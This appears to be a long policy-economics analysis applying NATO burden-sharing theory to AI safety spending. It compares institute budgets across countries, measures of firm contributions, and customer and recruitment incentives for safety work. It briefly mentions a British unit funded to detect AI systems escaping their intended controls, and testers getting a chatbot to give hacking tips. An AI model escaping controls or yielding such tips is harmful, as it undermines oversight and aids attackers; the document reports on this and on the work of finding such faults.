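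Most researchers explain that reversal by geography. Distance from Moscow accounts for almost half of the variation in European military aid in the Peterson Institute study, and government debt is the next best predictor. Funk Kirkegaard (2025), in *The European Union and the war in Ukraine*, likewise finds that most military aid from EU members came from countries that were close to Russia and had money to spare in 2022. For the others, he gives Olson's explanation that more distant countries have little reason to join in if Russia's neighbours can deal with the threat. Kanniainen and Lehtonen (2025), in *Supporting Ukraine Militarily*, add that a country's aid depends on what it expects to happen if Russia wins and how far it trusts NATO's promise to defend every member.

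None of this requires a private benefit. Estonia may gain more than Spain from a Russian defeat, but a shell sent by Denmark benefits Estonia as much as one Estonia sends itself. Aid to Ukraine may therefore resemble the case in which Big Atlantis dismisses the threat and Little Atlantis pays. The older alliance theory can explain that case without a joint product.

Yet fear alone does not easily explain why Estonia gave so much. Its economy is about a six-hundredth of the size of America's, so its 2.63 per cent came to little more than 1 per cent of American military aid. A country that cared only about the outcome of the war might have concluded that its own shells would hardly change that outcome. Estonia may have hoped to win the loyalty of allies it would need in a crisis, which is a private benefit, or to persuade larger countries to give more, which would multiply its effect on the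 public benefit. Its leaders may also have thought it right to help. The aid totals do not show how much each motive mattered.

Arms sales are another possible private benefit, but they explain the pattern of donations poorly. Massie and Tallová (2025), in *Friends in need, friends indeed?*, note that even donated weapons can support a country's defence industry and lead to future orders. If this were the main motive, France and Italy, which have large arms industries, should have been among the most generous donors for their size, but they were not.

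Massie and Tallová also tried to measure fear directly, by coding how 32 Western allies described Russia in their national security strategies. Researchers often infer it from a country's defence budget or its distance from the enemy. They then looked for combinations of conditions that went with high or low military aid in 2022. The Baltic states and Poland were the most typical strong supporters. Belgium, Romania and Canada were typical token donors, even though Romania borders Ukraine. The combinations covered 9 of the 13 largest contributors and 14 of the 19 token ones, so geography and fear leave nine of the 32 allies unexplained.

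Countries may also have influenced each other. In *Burden-Sharing in Action*, Kuokštytė and Kuokstis found signs in monthly and quarterly aid data that governments followed their neighbours and major allies instead of free-riding on them. This fits a joint-product model in which one contribution makes the next more valuable, as when one country's tanks need another's ammunition. It also fits a simpler explanation, in which a Russian offensive alarms several governments in the same month.

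The pattern has also changed over time. Trebesch and Nishikawa (2026) report in *Europe steps up* that Northern and Western Europe, especially Scandinavia, Germany and Britain, provided about 95 per cent of Europe's military aid in 2025, while aid from Eastern Europe continued to fall. This shows that living close to the threat was not enough to keep Eastern Europe's contributions up, and that a large economy's share can grow quickly once its government decides to act. Because these figures are shares of total aid, they do not show that Germany's burden overtook Estonia's.

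### What carries over to AI

The best-supported finding about NATO is that allies spend more when they have something of their own to protect. A threat to a border is local, and a country's own troops guard that border better than an ally's troops a thousand kilometres away. It is hard to find an equivalent in AI, because an AI catastrophe could reach any country, and no small state is obviously more exposed to one than the United States. The nearest parallel may be a country's need to know how models behave in its own hospitals and language.

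NATO also has a treaty and a common spending target. In 2014 its members pledged to move towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and in June 2025 they agreed on a new target of 5 per cent by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core defence. Some small allies may spend more because of the target, or because they fear that the United States will abandon them. No comparable agreement covers AI safety, so small states lack this source of pressure, and the NATO figures may overstate what they would contribute voluntarily. The lack of an agreement also helps researchers, because fewer contributions are likely to be a response to a formal target.

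AI safety spending is harder to measure than defence spending. NATO has an agreed definition of defence spending and decades of data, yet two careful studies still got different correlations for 2009. AI safety spending has no agreed definition. The international network of AI institutes also has only ten members, and one of them, the EU, overlaps with another, France. In a sample that small, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so a ranking of institute budgets could reveal only a very strong pattern. If no significant correlation appeared, moderate exploitation and moderate reversal would both remain possible.

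Other methods may transfer better. Researchers could code how seriously each government's AI strategy takes catastrophic risk, as Massie and Tallová did with Russia, and compare this with what the government spends. That would help separate spending motivated by fear from spending motivated by private benefits, though a government may write an alarming strategy to justify money it has already decided to spend. Researchers could also follow one country through a change in its private benefits, as they can with changes in borders when NATO enlarges. For example, if a country's institute lost its early access to new models and its testing budget was then cut, that would be better evidence that private benefits had motivated the spending than a comparison with a country that never had access.

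For companies, the NATO record offers even less guidance, because these studies do not cover members that compete for the same customers.

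## Whether small states and firms contribute more than their share

Britain plans to spend £60 million this financial year on its AI Security Institute. The US Congress gave the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, although the American economy is more than seven times as large. On these figures Britain contributes more than its share, but two countries are too few to show a pattern, and both figures leave out much of what each country does for AI safety.

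### What governments budget for their institutes

Institute budgets are easier to compare than total safety spending because the institutes do broadly similar work. The table gives annual budgets for five countries and the European Union. The last column is the burden, in dollars of institute budget per million dollars of GDP.

| | Annual budget | In US$ million | GDP (US$ trillion) | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
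| United States | $10m | 10.0 | 30.6 | 0.33 |
| European Union | €9.3m (assumed) | 10.7 | 21 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | £60m | 80.5 | 4.0 | 20.1 |
| Canada | C$10m | 7.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Australia | A$7.45m | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Singapore | S$10m (assumed) | 7.4 | 0.57 | 13.0 |

The GDP figures are approximate values for 2025. Pounds are converted at $1.34, the rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, and the other exchange rates are rough. Small errors in the GDP figures or exchange rates would not change the order of the five countries.

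The British figure comes from the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025), which planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations. DSIT calls its figures a guide, so actual spending may differ. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million without stating over how many years, so the table leaves it out. If the institute received this money in equal parts over the three years from April 2027, its annual budget would be £100 million and Britain's burden would rise from about 20 to about 34.

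Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional statement that is the source of the US figure of "up to" $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11.0 million and its requested budget for 2027 at $28.0 million. Even with the requested budget, the American burden would be 0.9, the lowest of the five countries.

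Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that Canada's national AI strategy, launched on 4 June 2026, also includes C$50 million for the institute. This could be new money or the original sum again. If it is new and also covers five years, Canada's burden doubles to about 6, still well below Singapore's.

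Australia has set aside A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The table uses the four-year average. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reports that the institute was to get A$3.5 million in the financial year then under way, so its spending started well below that average.

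The other two rows are much less certain. CFG traced Singapore's money to a S$50 million grant that set up its Digital Trust Centre in 2022, and could not tell how much remained by 2024. Spreading the grant over five years is an assumption, and some of it paid for work other than AI safety. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) also had to assume a five-year period for that money.

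Japan, South Korea, France and Germany are missing from the table. CFG described Japanese and French funding as unclear in 2024, and left out South Korea because it had announced too little about its plans. Germany decided to establish an institute only on 8 June 2026. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the institute began as a "virtual" body inside the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. Germany pays the staff who already work for those agencies, but their pay does not appear as an institute budget. All four economies are larger than Australia's and smaller than America's, which is the range where adding countries to the table would help most.

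Some published comparisons mix annual budgets with multi-year totals. The Center for AI Policy observed in 2024 that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore, but added that American funding was "middling at best" when annualised. In the table above, the American centre has a larger annual budget than the Canadian, Australian or Singaporean institute, but the American burden is low because the country's economy is so large.

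### A correlation from five countries

The usual NATO test compares allies' ranks by size and by burden. The same comparison for the five countries is below, with 1 marking the largest economy or the heaviest burden.

| Country | Rank by GDP | Rank by burden | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Australia | 4 | 4 | 0 |
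| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared gaps add up to 26, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.30.

This result runs against the exploitation prediction, but 82 of the 120 possible rankings of five countries give a correlation at least this far from zero. With so few countries, only a perfect match or reversal would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The negative correlation also depends on including the United States. Among the other four, the correlation is +0.40, because Britain has both the largest economy and the heaviest burden. The 1964 NATO result depended on the United States too, but in the opposite direction.

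Adding the EU gives −0.60, which is still not significant with six members. The AI Office fits the list poorly because it is also a regulator, and because France and Germany have their own institutes. Its rank is fairly secure, though, since its burden would remain below Australia's even if it had spent the whole €46.5 million in one year.

### Size measured by the AI industry

We can also compare a country's safety contribution with the size of its AI industry. The Center for AI Policy used private AI investment to argue that American spending on safety does not match spending on progress.

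Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in Britain and $2.9 billion in Canada. The British institute's annual budget equals about 1.8 per cent of private AI investment in its country, compared with 0.25 per cent for the Canadian institute and 0.009 per cent for the American centre. Britain's burden is therefore almost 200 times America's relative to private AI investment, and about 60 times relative to GDP.

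The correlation for these three countries is −0.50 by either measure, because their ranks stay the same. For all five, the exact value depends on how Australia and Singapore rank, but it cannot be above zero because the largest country also has the lightest burden. The squared gap between that country's two ranks is 16, and the other four countries add at least 4 in total. A sum of 20 gives a correlation of zero, and any higher sum gives a negative one.

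This measure makes the United States look like a free-rider largely because American companies attract far more AI investment than those of any other country. A government budget of a few million dollars looks small by comparison. Some of that investment also pays for safety work inside the companies, which the measure includes in America's size but not in its contribution.

### What the United States would have to spend

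Companies mostly do not disclose their safety spending, so it is easier to work out how much of it would change the result. The table shows how much the United States would have to spend each year to match each country's burden relative to GDP.

| To match | US spending needed (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Australia | 85 |
| Canada | 96 |
| Singapore | 397 |
| United Kingdom | 616 |

A broader definition of government spending narrows the gap between the United States and both Canada and Australia. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the leaders of the appropriations committees, notes that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the testing centre. If all $55 million counts as safety work, the American burden rises to 1.8, and Canada's and Australia's burdens are less than twice that.

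Congress has also considered spending more. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. At $100 million, the United States would have overtaken Canada and Australia, and the correlation for the five countries would have changed from −0.30 to +0.20. The correlation is too fragile to support a general theory, since one amendment to one bill could reverse it.

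Crediting American companies' safety spending to the United States could change the result much more. The companies would have to spend about $610 million a year, on top of the federal centre's budget, to bring the American burden up to Britain's. That would fund around 600 safety researchers across the American industry if each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, or about 300 at $2 million each. Neither number is implausible for the country with most of the leading developers, but without company accounts this is a guess. If the companies spent more than $610 million, the United States would have the heaviest burden of the five and the correlation would rise to +0.70.

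If size is measured by private AI investment instead of GDP, the same companies would need to spend almost $2 billion to match Britain. The choice of measure could therefore change which country carries the heavier burden. If American companies spent $1 billion a year on safety, the United States would carry a heavier burden than Britain relative to GDP but a lighter one relative to AI investment.

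Treating the other countries the same way would mean crediting Canada with Cohere's safety work and deciding whether Google DeepMind's research belongs to Britain, where the laboratory is based, or to the United States, where its owner is based. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. Counting that as British spending would attribute two American companies' contribution to Britain.

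Combining government and company contributions gives a better measure of whether small countries carry more than large ones, because the theory is about who bears the cost of a shared good. If American taxpayers contribute little because American companies already do a lot, the country as a whole is not leaving the work to others. This is true even though a government can't always take credit for what its companies do, since it may neither pay for the work nor want it. However, nobody can calculate the combined figure from what companies disclose.

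### Where safety spending ends

The amount of safety spending in Britain's October 2026 Budget depends on how "safety" is defined. The institute's additional £120 million plainly counts. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. Including the unit brings the total to £160 million.

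The other security items are harder to classify. The government promised £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. It also promised £165 million to detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures. Including all of these brings the total to £479 million, about four times the institute's share.

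Most of this extra spending protects Britain itself. Better cyber security at a hospital in Leeds does little for one in Toronto, although a new way of detecting pathogens could help both. As the definition widens, a larger share of the total goes to private benefits that a country would buy whatever its allies did. A country could therefore have a heavy burden by a broad count without contributing much to other countries' safety.

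Researchers also have to avoid counting the same money twice. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its safety institute would give $1 million to alignment research run by the British institute. A researcher who credits Canada with its institute's whole budget and Britain with the whole British research fund would include that money in both countries' totals. The $1 million is a small part of the British fund, but it equals a tenth of the Canadian institute's average annual budget.

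### What the money produces

Two institutes with the same budget may benefit others to very different degrees. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's institute, with about 100 staff, found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. If only published work counted, the American contribution would now be smaller than its low budget suggests.

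Publication is a poor measure of public benefit, though. The British institute keeps much of its research private, but it reports faults to the companies whose models it tests. Its testers recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours of work. Companies try to fix such faults, and a repaired safeguard protects users in every country. The American centre's unpublished tests might do the same good, but outsiders can't check.

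The British budget is also an incomplete measure of cost because it leaves out the pay that staff give up. The Star reports that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If 20 of them each gave up $2 million a year, they would forgo $40 million in total, half the institute's annual budget. The staff bear that cost, not British taxpayers, and at least one of the team leaders is American. Part of what looks like a national contribution may therefore come from individuals who care about the work.

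Most of the £60 million budget goes on things other than salaries. Even if all 100 employees earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million, about a quarter of the total. The institute also gives research grants, and testing advanced models takes a lot of computing. In a comparison of budgets, a country that pays for outside research appears to carry a heavier burden than one that only employs the same number of testers. Comparing staff numbers instead would probably bring Britain closer to the others.

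### The countries that give nothing

Every country in the table has an institute. Well over a hundred countries have smaller economies than Singapore's, and most of them don't have one. NATO researchers could start from a fixed list of members, which included Luxembourg despite its small defence budget. In AI, a country usually gets onto the list by doing something that others notice.

If ten countries with smaller economies than Singapore's and no AI safety spending were added to the original five, the correlation would rise from −0.30 to about +0.78. With 15 countries, any correlation above roughly 0.52 is significant, so this would be strong evidence for the exploitation prediction. The original figures are unchanged, and the result differs only because small countries that do not contribute were added.

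This calculation is no fairer than the first. Some of those countries have hardly any AI industry or technical staff, so their lack of spending may reflect limited capacity more than unwillingness. The calculation also omits large countries that contribute little, and adding them would bring the correlation back down. Germany, for example, has a larger economy than Britain but had no institute until the summer of 2026. A proper list would include every country above some minimum income, whether or not it had shown interest in AI safety.

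The minimum cost of running an institute could also make small countries seem to contribute more than their share. The American, Canadian, Australian and Singaporean budgets all lie between about $5 million and $10 million a year, although the largest of these economies is more than fifty times the size of the smallest. Perhaps an institute needs roughly $5 million a year to hire enough experts to be worth having. A small country that wants to spend $1 million then has to choose between spending five times as much and spending nothing. The table will include only the small countries that go ahead, and their burdens will be heavy relative to GDP.

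The budgets therefore give some evidence of how much a country gives its institute, but only for countries that have decided to open one. The figures on aid to Ukraine do not have this gap because they include countries that gave almost nothing.

### Small and large firms

There is much less evidence on firms than on states. No count of safety staff, papers or spending seems to cover both large and small AI companies on the same terms. The Star mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have teams working on safety controls but does not give their size. Cohere's agreement with Canada's safety institute shows that a smaller company takes part in safety work, but not what it spends or how that compares with its rivals' spending.

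Even with a complete count, choosing a denominator would be difficult. Suppose a small company has 200 employees, 20 of them in safety, and annual revenue of $50 million. A large company has 100,000 employees and annual revenue of $200 billion, but only 5,000 of its employees work on AI, and 400 of those work on safety. At both companies, each safety employee costs $1 million a year.

| Measure of burden | Small company | Large company |
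|---|---|---|
| Safety staff as a share of AI staff | 10% | 8% |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 10% | 0.4% |
| Safety spending as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.2% |

The two companies are nearly level by the first measure, but the small one carries 200 times the burden by the last. Both results are correct. They differ because a young AI company often has many researchers and few customers, while a company like Google earns most of its money from other products. Measuring contributions against revenue therefore makes almost any research-heavy start-up look generous, whatever its researchers work on. The share of AI staff is a better measure because it shows how a company divides people it could have used on either task.

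Counting papers adds its own problems. A company may publish many papers to attract researchers, or few because its safety work reveals how its models function. A simple count also treats a paper that took a month the same as one that took twenty people a year. A paper with authors at several companies can count once for each company or be split among them, and the choice can change the ranking.

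Small firms are easier to overlook than small states. A government's spending on an institute appears in its budget, but a start-up that does no safety work publishes nothing. Lists of companies that sign agreements or release safety papers will therefore include nearly all the large firms, which journalists and researchers watch anyway, but only the most committed small ones. A comparison based on such a list would show small firms overcontributing even if the typical small firm did nothing.

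Following one company as it grows would avoid some of these difficulties. The Star reports that Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. If the share of its researchers who work on safety had fallen steadily over those years, that would suggest that being small contributed to its earlier effort, but if the share had not fallen, the founders' convictions would be a more natural explanation. Testing this would require Anthropic to publish staff figures for each year, using the same definition of safety throughout.

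### Which claims of overcontribution hold up

The best-supported claim is that the British government spends more on its institute, relative to GDP, than the American government spends on its centre. Even if all $55 million of NIST's AI money is counted for the American side and only the £60 million for the British side, Britain spends about 11 times as large a share of its GDP. This comparison covers only government spending, and large enough safety spending by American companies could reverse it for the two countries as a whole.

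Britain is also an awkward example of a small contributor. It is small beside the United States but has a larger economy than Canada, Australia or Singapore, and it carries a heavier burden than any of those three. Among the four smaller countries, then, the link between size and burden leans towards the exploitation prediction. Britain stands out as a middle-sized country that spends unusually heavily, and reasons particular to it might explain that better than its size does.

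Canada and Australia overcontribute relative to the United States only if American spending is defined fairly narrowly. A total of about $100 million in American spending would erase the difference, and American companies alone may well spend that much. Singapore's burden looks much heavier, but that estimate rests on a 2022 grant and an assumption about how long the money lasts. There is no support for the claim that small states generally contribute more than their share, because the figures leave out most of them. It remains unclear whether small firms contribute more or less than their share.

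Britain's institute costs only about 0.002 per cent of GDP, roughly a thousandth of NATO's old 2 per cent target for defence. In the joint-product model, a small contributor's private benefit must cover most of its spending, which means close to $7 million a year for Canada and about $5 million for Australia. A few investment decisions or one useful change to a technical standard could be worth that much to a rich country. Britain would need private benefits closer to $80 million a year, and more once the additional £120 million arrives.

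## Whether customers and skilled staff reward safety work

A company that takes more care than its rivals may attract customers who trust it and staff who want to work there. Either private benefit could be large enough to make a small firm overcontribute. Consumers say they would pay extra for privacy, and Anthropic has been unusually good at attracting engineers. But there is little evidence that customers or staff reward work on catastrophic risk in particular.

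### How buyers judge safety they cannot see

Most buyers cannot check whether an AI model is safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that consumers cannot evaluate aviation software either. When a safe model and a risky one look alike, buyers pay the same for both, so the careful company cannot recover what it spent on safety.

A careful company can get round this with a signal, something careless companies would find harder or more expensive to copy. An outside audit is one example, because a company with poor records has to put them in order before it can pass. Published test results are another, as long as outsiders can repeat the tests.

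A signal such as a safety audit should matter most for companies that buyers know little about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers think an unknown start-up has a 50 per cent chance of being careful and a famous company a 90 per cent chance. Careful companies pass the audit 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 30 per cent. If both companies pass, buyers' confidence rises to 75 per cent for the start-up and 96 per cent for the famous company. The start-up gains this much only if careless companies usually fail the audit. If they passed 80 per cent of the time, confidence in the start-up would rise only to 53 per cent.

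Even if developers could signal their safety work perfectly, buyers would reward only the kinds of safety they want. *The Role of Cooperation* cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers both the cars' buyers and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets encourage care where accidents harm customers but do too little about catastrophes that harm other people. For example, a hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes about its patients, but it has little reason to pay more for one that strangers cannot use to design a weapon.

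### What users say they would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, who each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed at random in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. From these choices, Zou estimated that users would pay an extra $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

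None of these features concerns accidents or dangerous capabilities. The feature users valued most may even work against safety, because a company may need staff to read suspicious conversations to catch people misusing its model. The amounts are also hypothetical. Only 18 per cent of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

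*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and participants who used the experiment's personalised AI tended to bid too much. These results are encouraging for companies that invest in data security, but a real label could hardly guarantee that data will never leak, and the paper suggests that few companies could send such a strong signal.

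Zou's figures allow a rough comparison with the cost of safety work. The invented small company from the earlier comparison of firms' burdens spends $20 million a year on safety and has revenue of $50 million. If all its revenue came from subscriptions at $20 a month, it would have about 208,000 subscribers. If every subscriber paid another $11.20 a month for safety, the company would earn an extra $28 million a year, more than it spends on safety. If only 18 per cent paid, it would earn an extra $5 million, a quarter of its safety spending. A company with a hundred times as many subscribers would earn a hundred times as much, so this benefit gives the small company no advantage for its size.

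Trust may also have more effect on how many people buy than on how much each pays. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI service (odds ratio 1.52 for monthly payments), but they did not offer larger amounts. A company with more potential customers would therefore gain more from being trusted. However, the paper measured trust in AI generally, which could benefit a careless company as much as a careful one.

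Nobody seems to have run a choice experiment that measures how much people would pay for lower catastrophic risk. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) is a registered plan for a larger study, with about 5,000 American adults. The features it lists are the type of provider, performance, access and price.

Some safeguards may drive customers away. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 active AI users. In the written answers, the most common frustrations were false statements and content filtering. These users would probably welcome a more accurate model but may dislike one that refuses more requests. More than 80 per cent used at least two AI platforms, so they can easily try another after a refusal. Some had chosen Grok for its content policy. The sample, recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks, overrepresents enthusiasts,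 who may dislike filters more than most people do.

### Trust before and after people try a product

Anthropic has made safety central to its public image, so its public standing is a fair test of whether such an image wins trust. Zou asked people which AI platforms they trusted most. Among those who knew of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, but did not use it, 41 per cent put it in their top three. The figure for ChatGPT among people who did not use it was 54 per cent, and for Gemini it was 60 per cent. Among Claude's own users, 76 per cent put it in their top three.

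Claude's reputation for safety has apparently not made people who don't use it trust it more than its better-known rivals. Zou's survey cannot show whether using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. Either way, the audit example leaves out that fewer buyers will notice a signal from a small, unknown company, even though the signal can change their opinion of it more.

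Businesses may care more about safety than consumers do, because they have lawyers and security teams to satisfy, but good surveys of what they want are scarce. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the enterprise market. That lead could reflect trust, but it could also reflect how well Claude writes software. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33 per cent of coding tasks but for only 7 per cent of users overall.

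### How investors react

Investors may punish careless companies even if customers do not. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American share prices after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, which drew investors' attention to the technology's promise and dangers. They compared companies by ESG score, a rating of how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over two weeks, shares in companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than shares in those with high scores, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The link was strongest for scores on privacy and data security.

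Most of the reward came from staying out of the bottom fifth of companies, which did 2.3 points worse than those in the middle. Differences higher up were small, so a company that already manages its risks about as well as others would gain little by doing more, but overcontribution depends on a reward for unusual effort. The study also leaves out technology firms, so it covers companies that use AI but not those that develop it.

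Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that share prices fell because investors wanted compensation for a greater risk of disaster. The fall does not mean that investors expected customers to leave. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts for low-scoring companies any differently from those for high-scoring ones, but the relative cost of insuring against a collapse in low-scoring shares rose. Ceccarelli and Wang also report that buying low-scoring shares and betting against high-scoring ones returned about 55 per cent over 2023 and 2024 among companies with high exposure to AI. That seems far too much for this explanation alone, because buying a share a few per cent cheaper adds only a few per cent to its later return.

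*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) looks at what happened after actual failures at five American companies. Their shares did 21 per cent worse than expected on average, while the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. Five companies are too few for a reliable average, and other bad news may have contributed to such a large fall.

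If the pattern held more widely, a company would have a strong private reason to prevent its own accidents, but it would still ignore much of the damage. When the rest of an industry is worth 160 times as much as the company that fails, a 0.13 per cent fall in its value costs its shareholders about as much as the failing company's own shareholders lose. An accident at a leading AI developer could hurt its rivals by far more than 0.13 per cent, because they sell very similar technology and the public may blame all of them.

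### What a certificate is worth

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI. It requires them to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, and private auditors check compliance. CEPA, a think tank, calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among its holders.

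The length of the audit depends on how many people work on AI. Sensiba, an auditing firm, gives the following estimates for companies that handle the whole life cycle of an AI product. The last column shows the audit days divided by the largest headcount in each range.

| People working on AI | Audit days | Audit days per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 0.19 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 0.07 |

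A company with 10 people working on AI therefore needs almost seven times as much auditing per person as one with 175. ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* gives a total cost of £8,000 to £15,000 for organisations with up to 50 staff, while Elevate Consult gives $85,000 to $150,000 for those with 50 to 200. Both companies sell help with certification, and their figures probably include different amounts of preparation.

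Even $150,000 is not much for an established software company. If it keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit, $300,000 in new sales would cover the cost, and a single large customer that insists on certification could bring in that much. A start-up with no large customers may be unable to afford the $150,000. CEPA also warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost and complexity if they must also meet a separate European standard.

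As with institute budgets, these fixed costs can make small firms look generous, because lists of certified companies leave out the small firms that decided not to pay.

The certificate still explains very little safety spending. $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of the $20 million that the invented company spends on its safety team. The certificate is also pass or fail, so a company that has passed gets no further reward for hiring another safety researcher.

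Demand for the certificate is hard to judge. NovelVista, a training company, estimates that about 350 organisations were certified in mid-2026, but ISO, one of the two bodies behind the standard, keeps no official count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older standard for information security. Auditors have also only recently been approved to issue the AI certificate. BSI (2025), a British certification company, announced in November 2025 that it had become the first auditor with British accreditation to do so. If the AI certificate becomes as common as the one for information security, buyers may start to require it, but it will no longer make a careful company stand out.

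### Whether the rewards follow real safety

A certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks. CEPA stresses that a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or stop people from misusing Claude. A certificate may also cover only part of a business. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud company, obtained in November 2024 covers four named services.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hold certificates, yet The Star reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. A company can have a sound process and still sell a model with faults. A buyer cannot use the certificate to tell which of these developers is safest, and a developer that fixed more faults than its rivals would hold the same certificate as before.

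Share prices and surveys are not much better evidence. Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about low-scoring companies, and investors may misjudge which companies will have accidents. Users who do not know whether an assistant trains on their conversations are unlikely to know how its developer tests for dangerous capabilities.

A company that followed its customers' wishes would probably improve accuracy and privacy and reduce refusals. Better accuracy and privacy would make the product safer for its users, while fewer refusals could make it more dangerous for everyone else. Customer trust may therefore explain why a firm does a lot of work it calls safety, but it is a weak explanation for work on catastrophic risk.

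### How safety work could lower the wage bill

Some people accept lower pay for work they value, and economists call the difference a compensating differential. If a researcher would choose $700,000 at a careful company over $800,000 at a careless one, the careful company can save up to $100,000 a year on that researcher's salary. It could instead offer $800,000 and attract somebody better.

Only some of these wage savings are private benefits in the joint-product model. When safety researchers accept lower pay, the saving lowers *p*, the price of contributing. But when engineers who build ordinary products accept lower pay because their company is careful, the saving is a private benefit, a separate return on the company's safety work. Rivals do not share this return, because each engineer normally works for one employer at a time.

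The recruitment benefit could favour small companies, because only a limited number of people will give up money to work for a careful company. Suppose 200 skilled people would each accept $200,000 a year less to do so. A company with 50 technical staff could fill every post from this group and save $10 million a year, or $200,000 per post. A company with 5,000 technical staff could hire all 200 and save $40 million, but only $8,000 per post. The larger company would save even less if it had to pay everyone in the same job equally. There is therefore a clearer reason to expect less-than-proportional growth with company size in the recruitment benefit than in customer trust, although nobody seems to have measured how many people would accept lower pay to work for a careful company.

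For wage savings to cover the invented company's $20 million safety bill, each of the 180 employees outside its safety team would have to accept about $111,000 a year less. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that packages for top software engineers had passed $700,000 by around 2023. A committed engineer might accept a cut of about 16 per cent from such a package, but the company would need 180 engineers willing to do so.

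### What the hiring figures show

Anthropic has the strongest record of keeping staff among the leading companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

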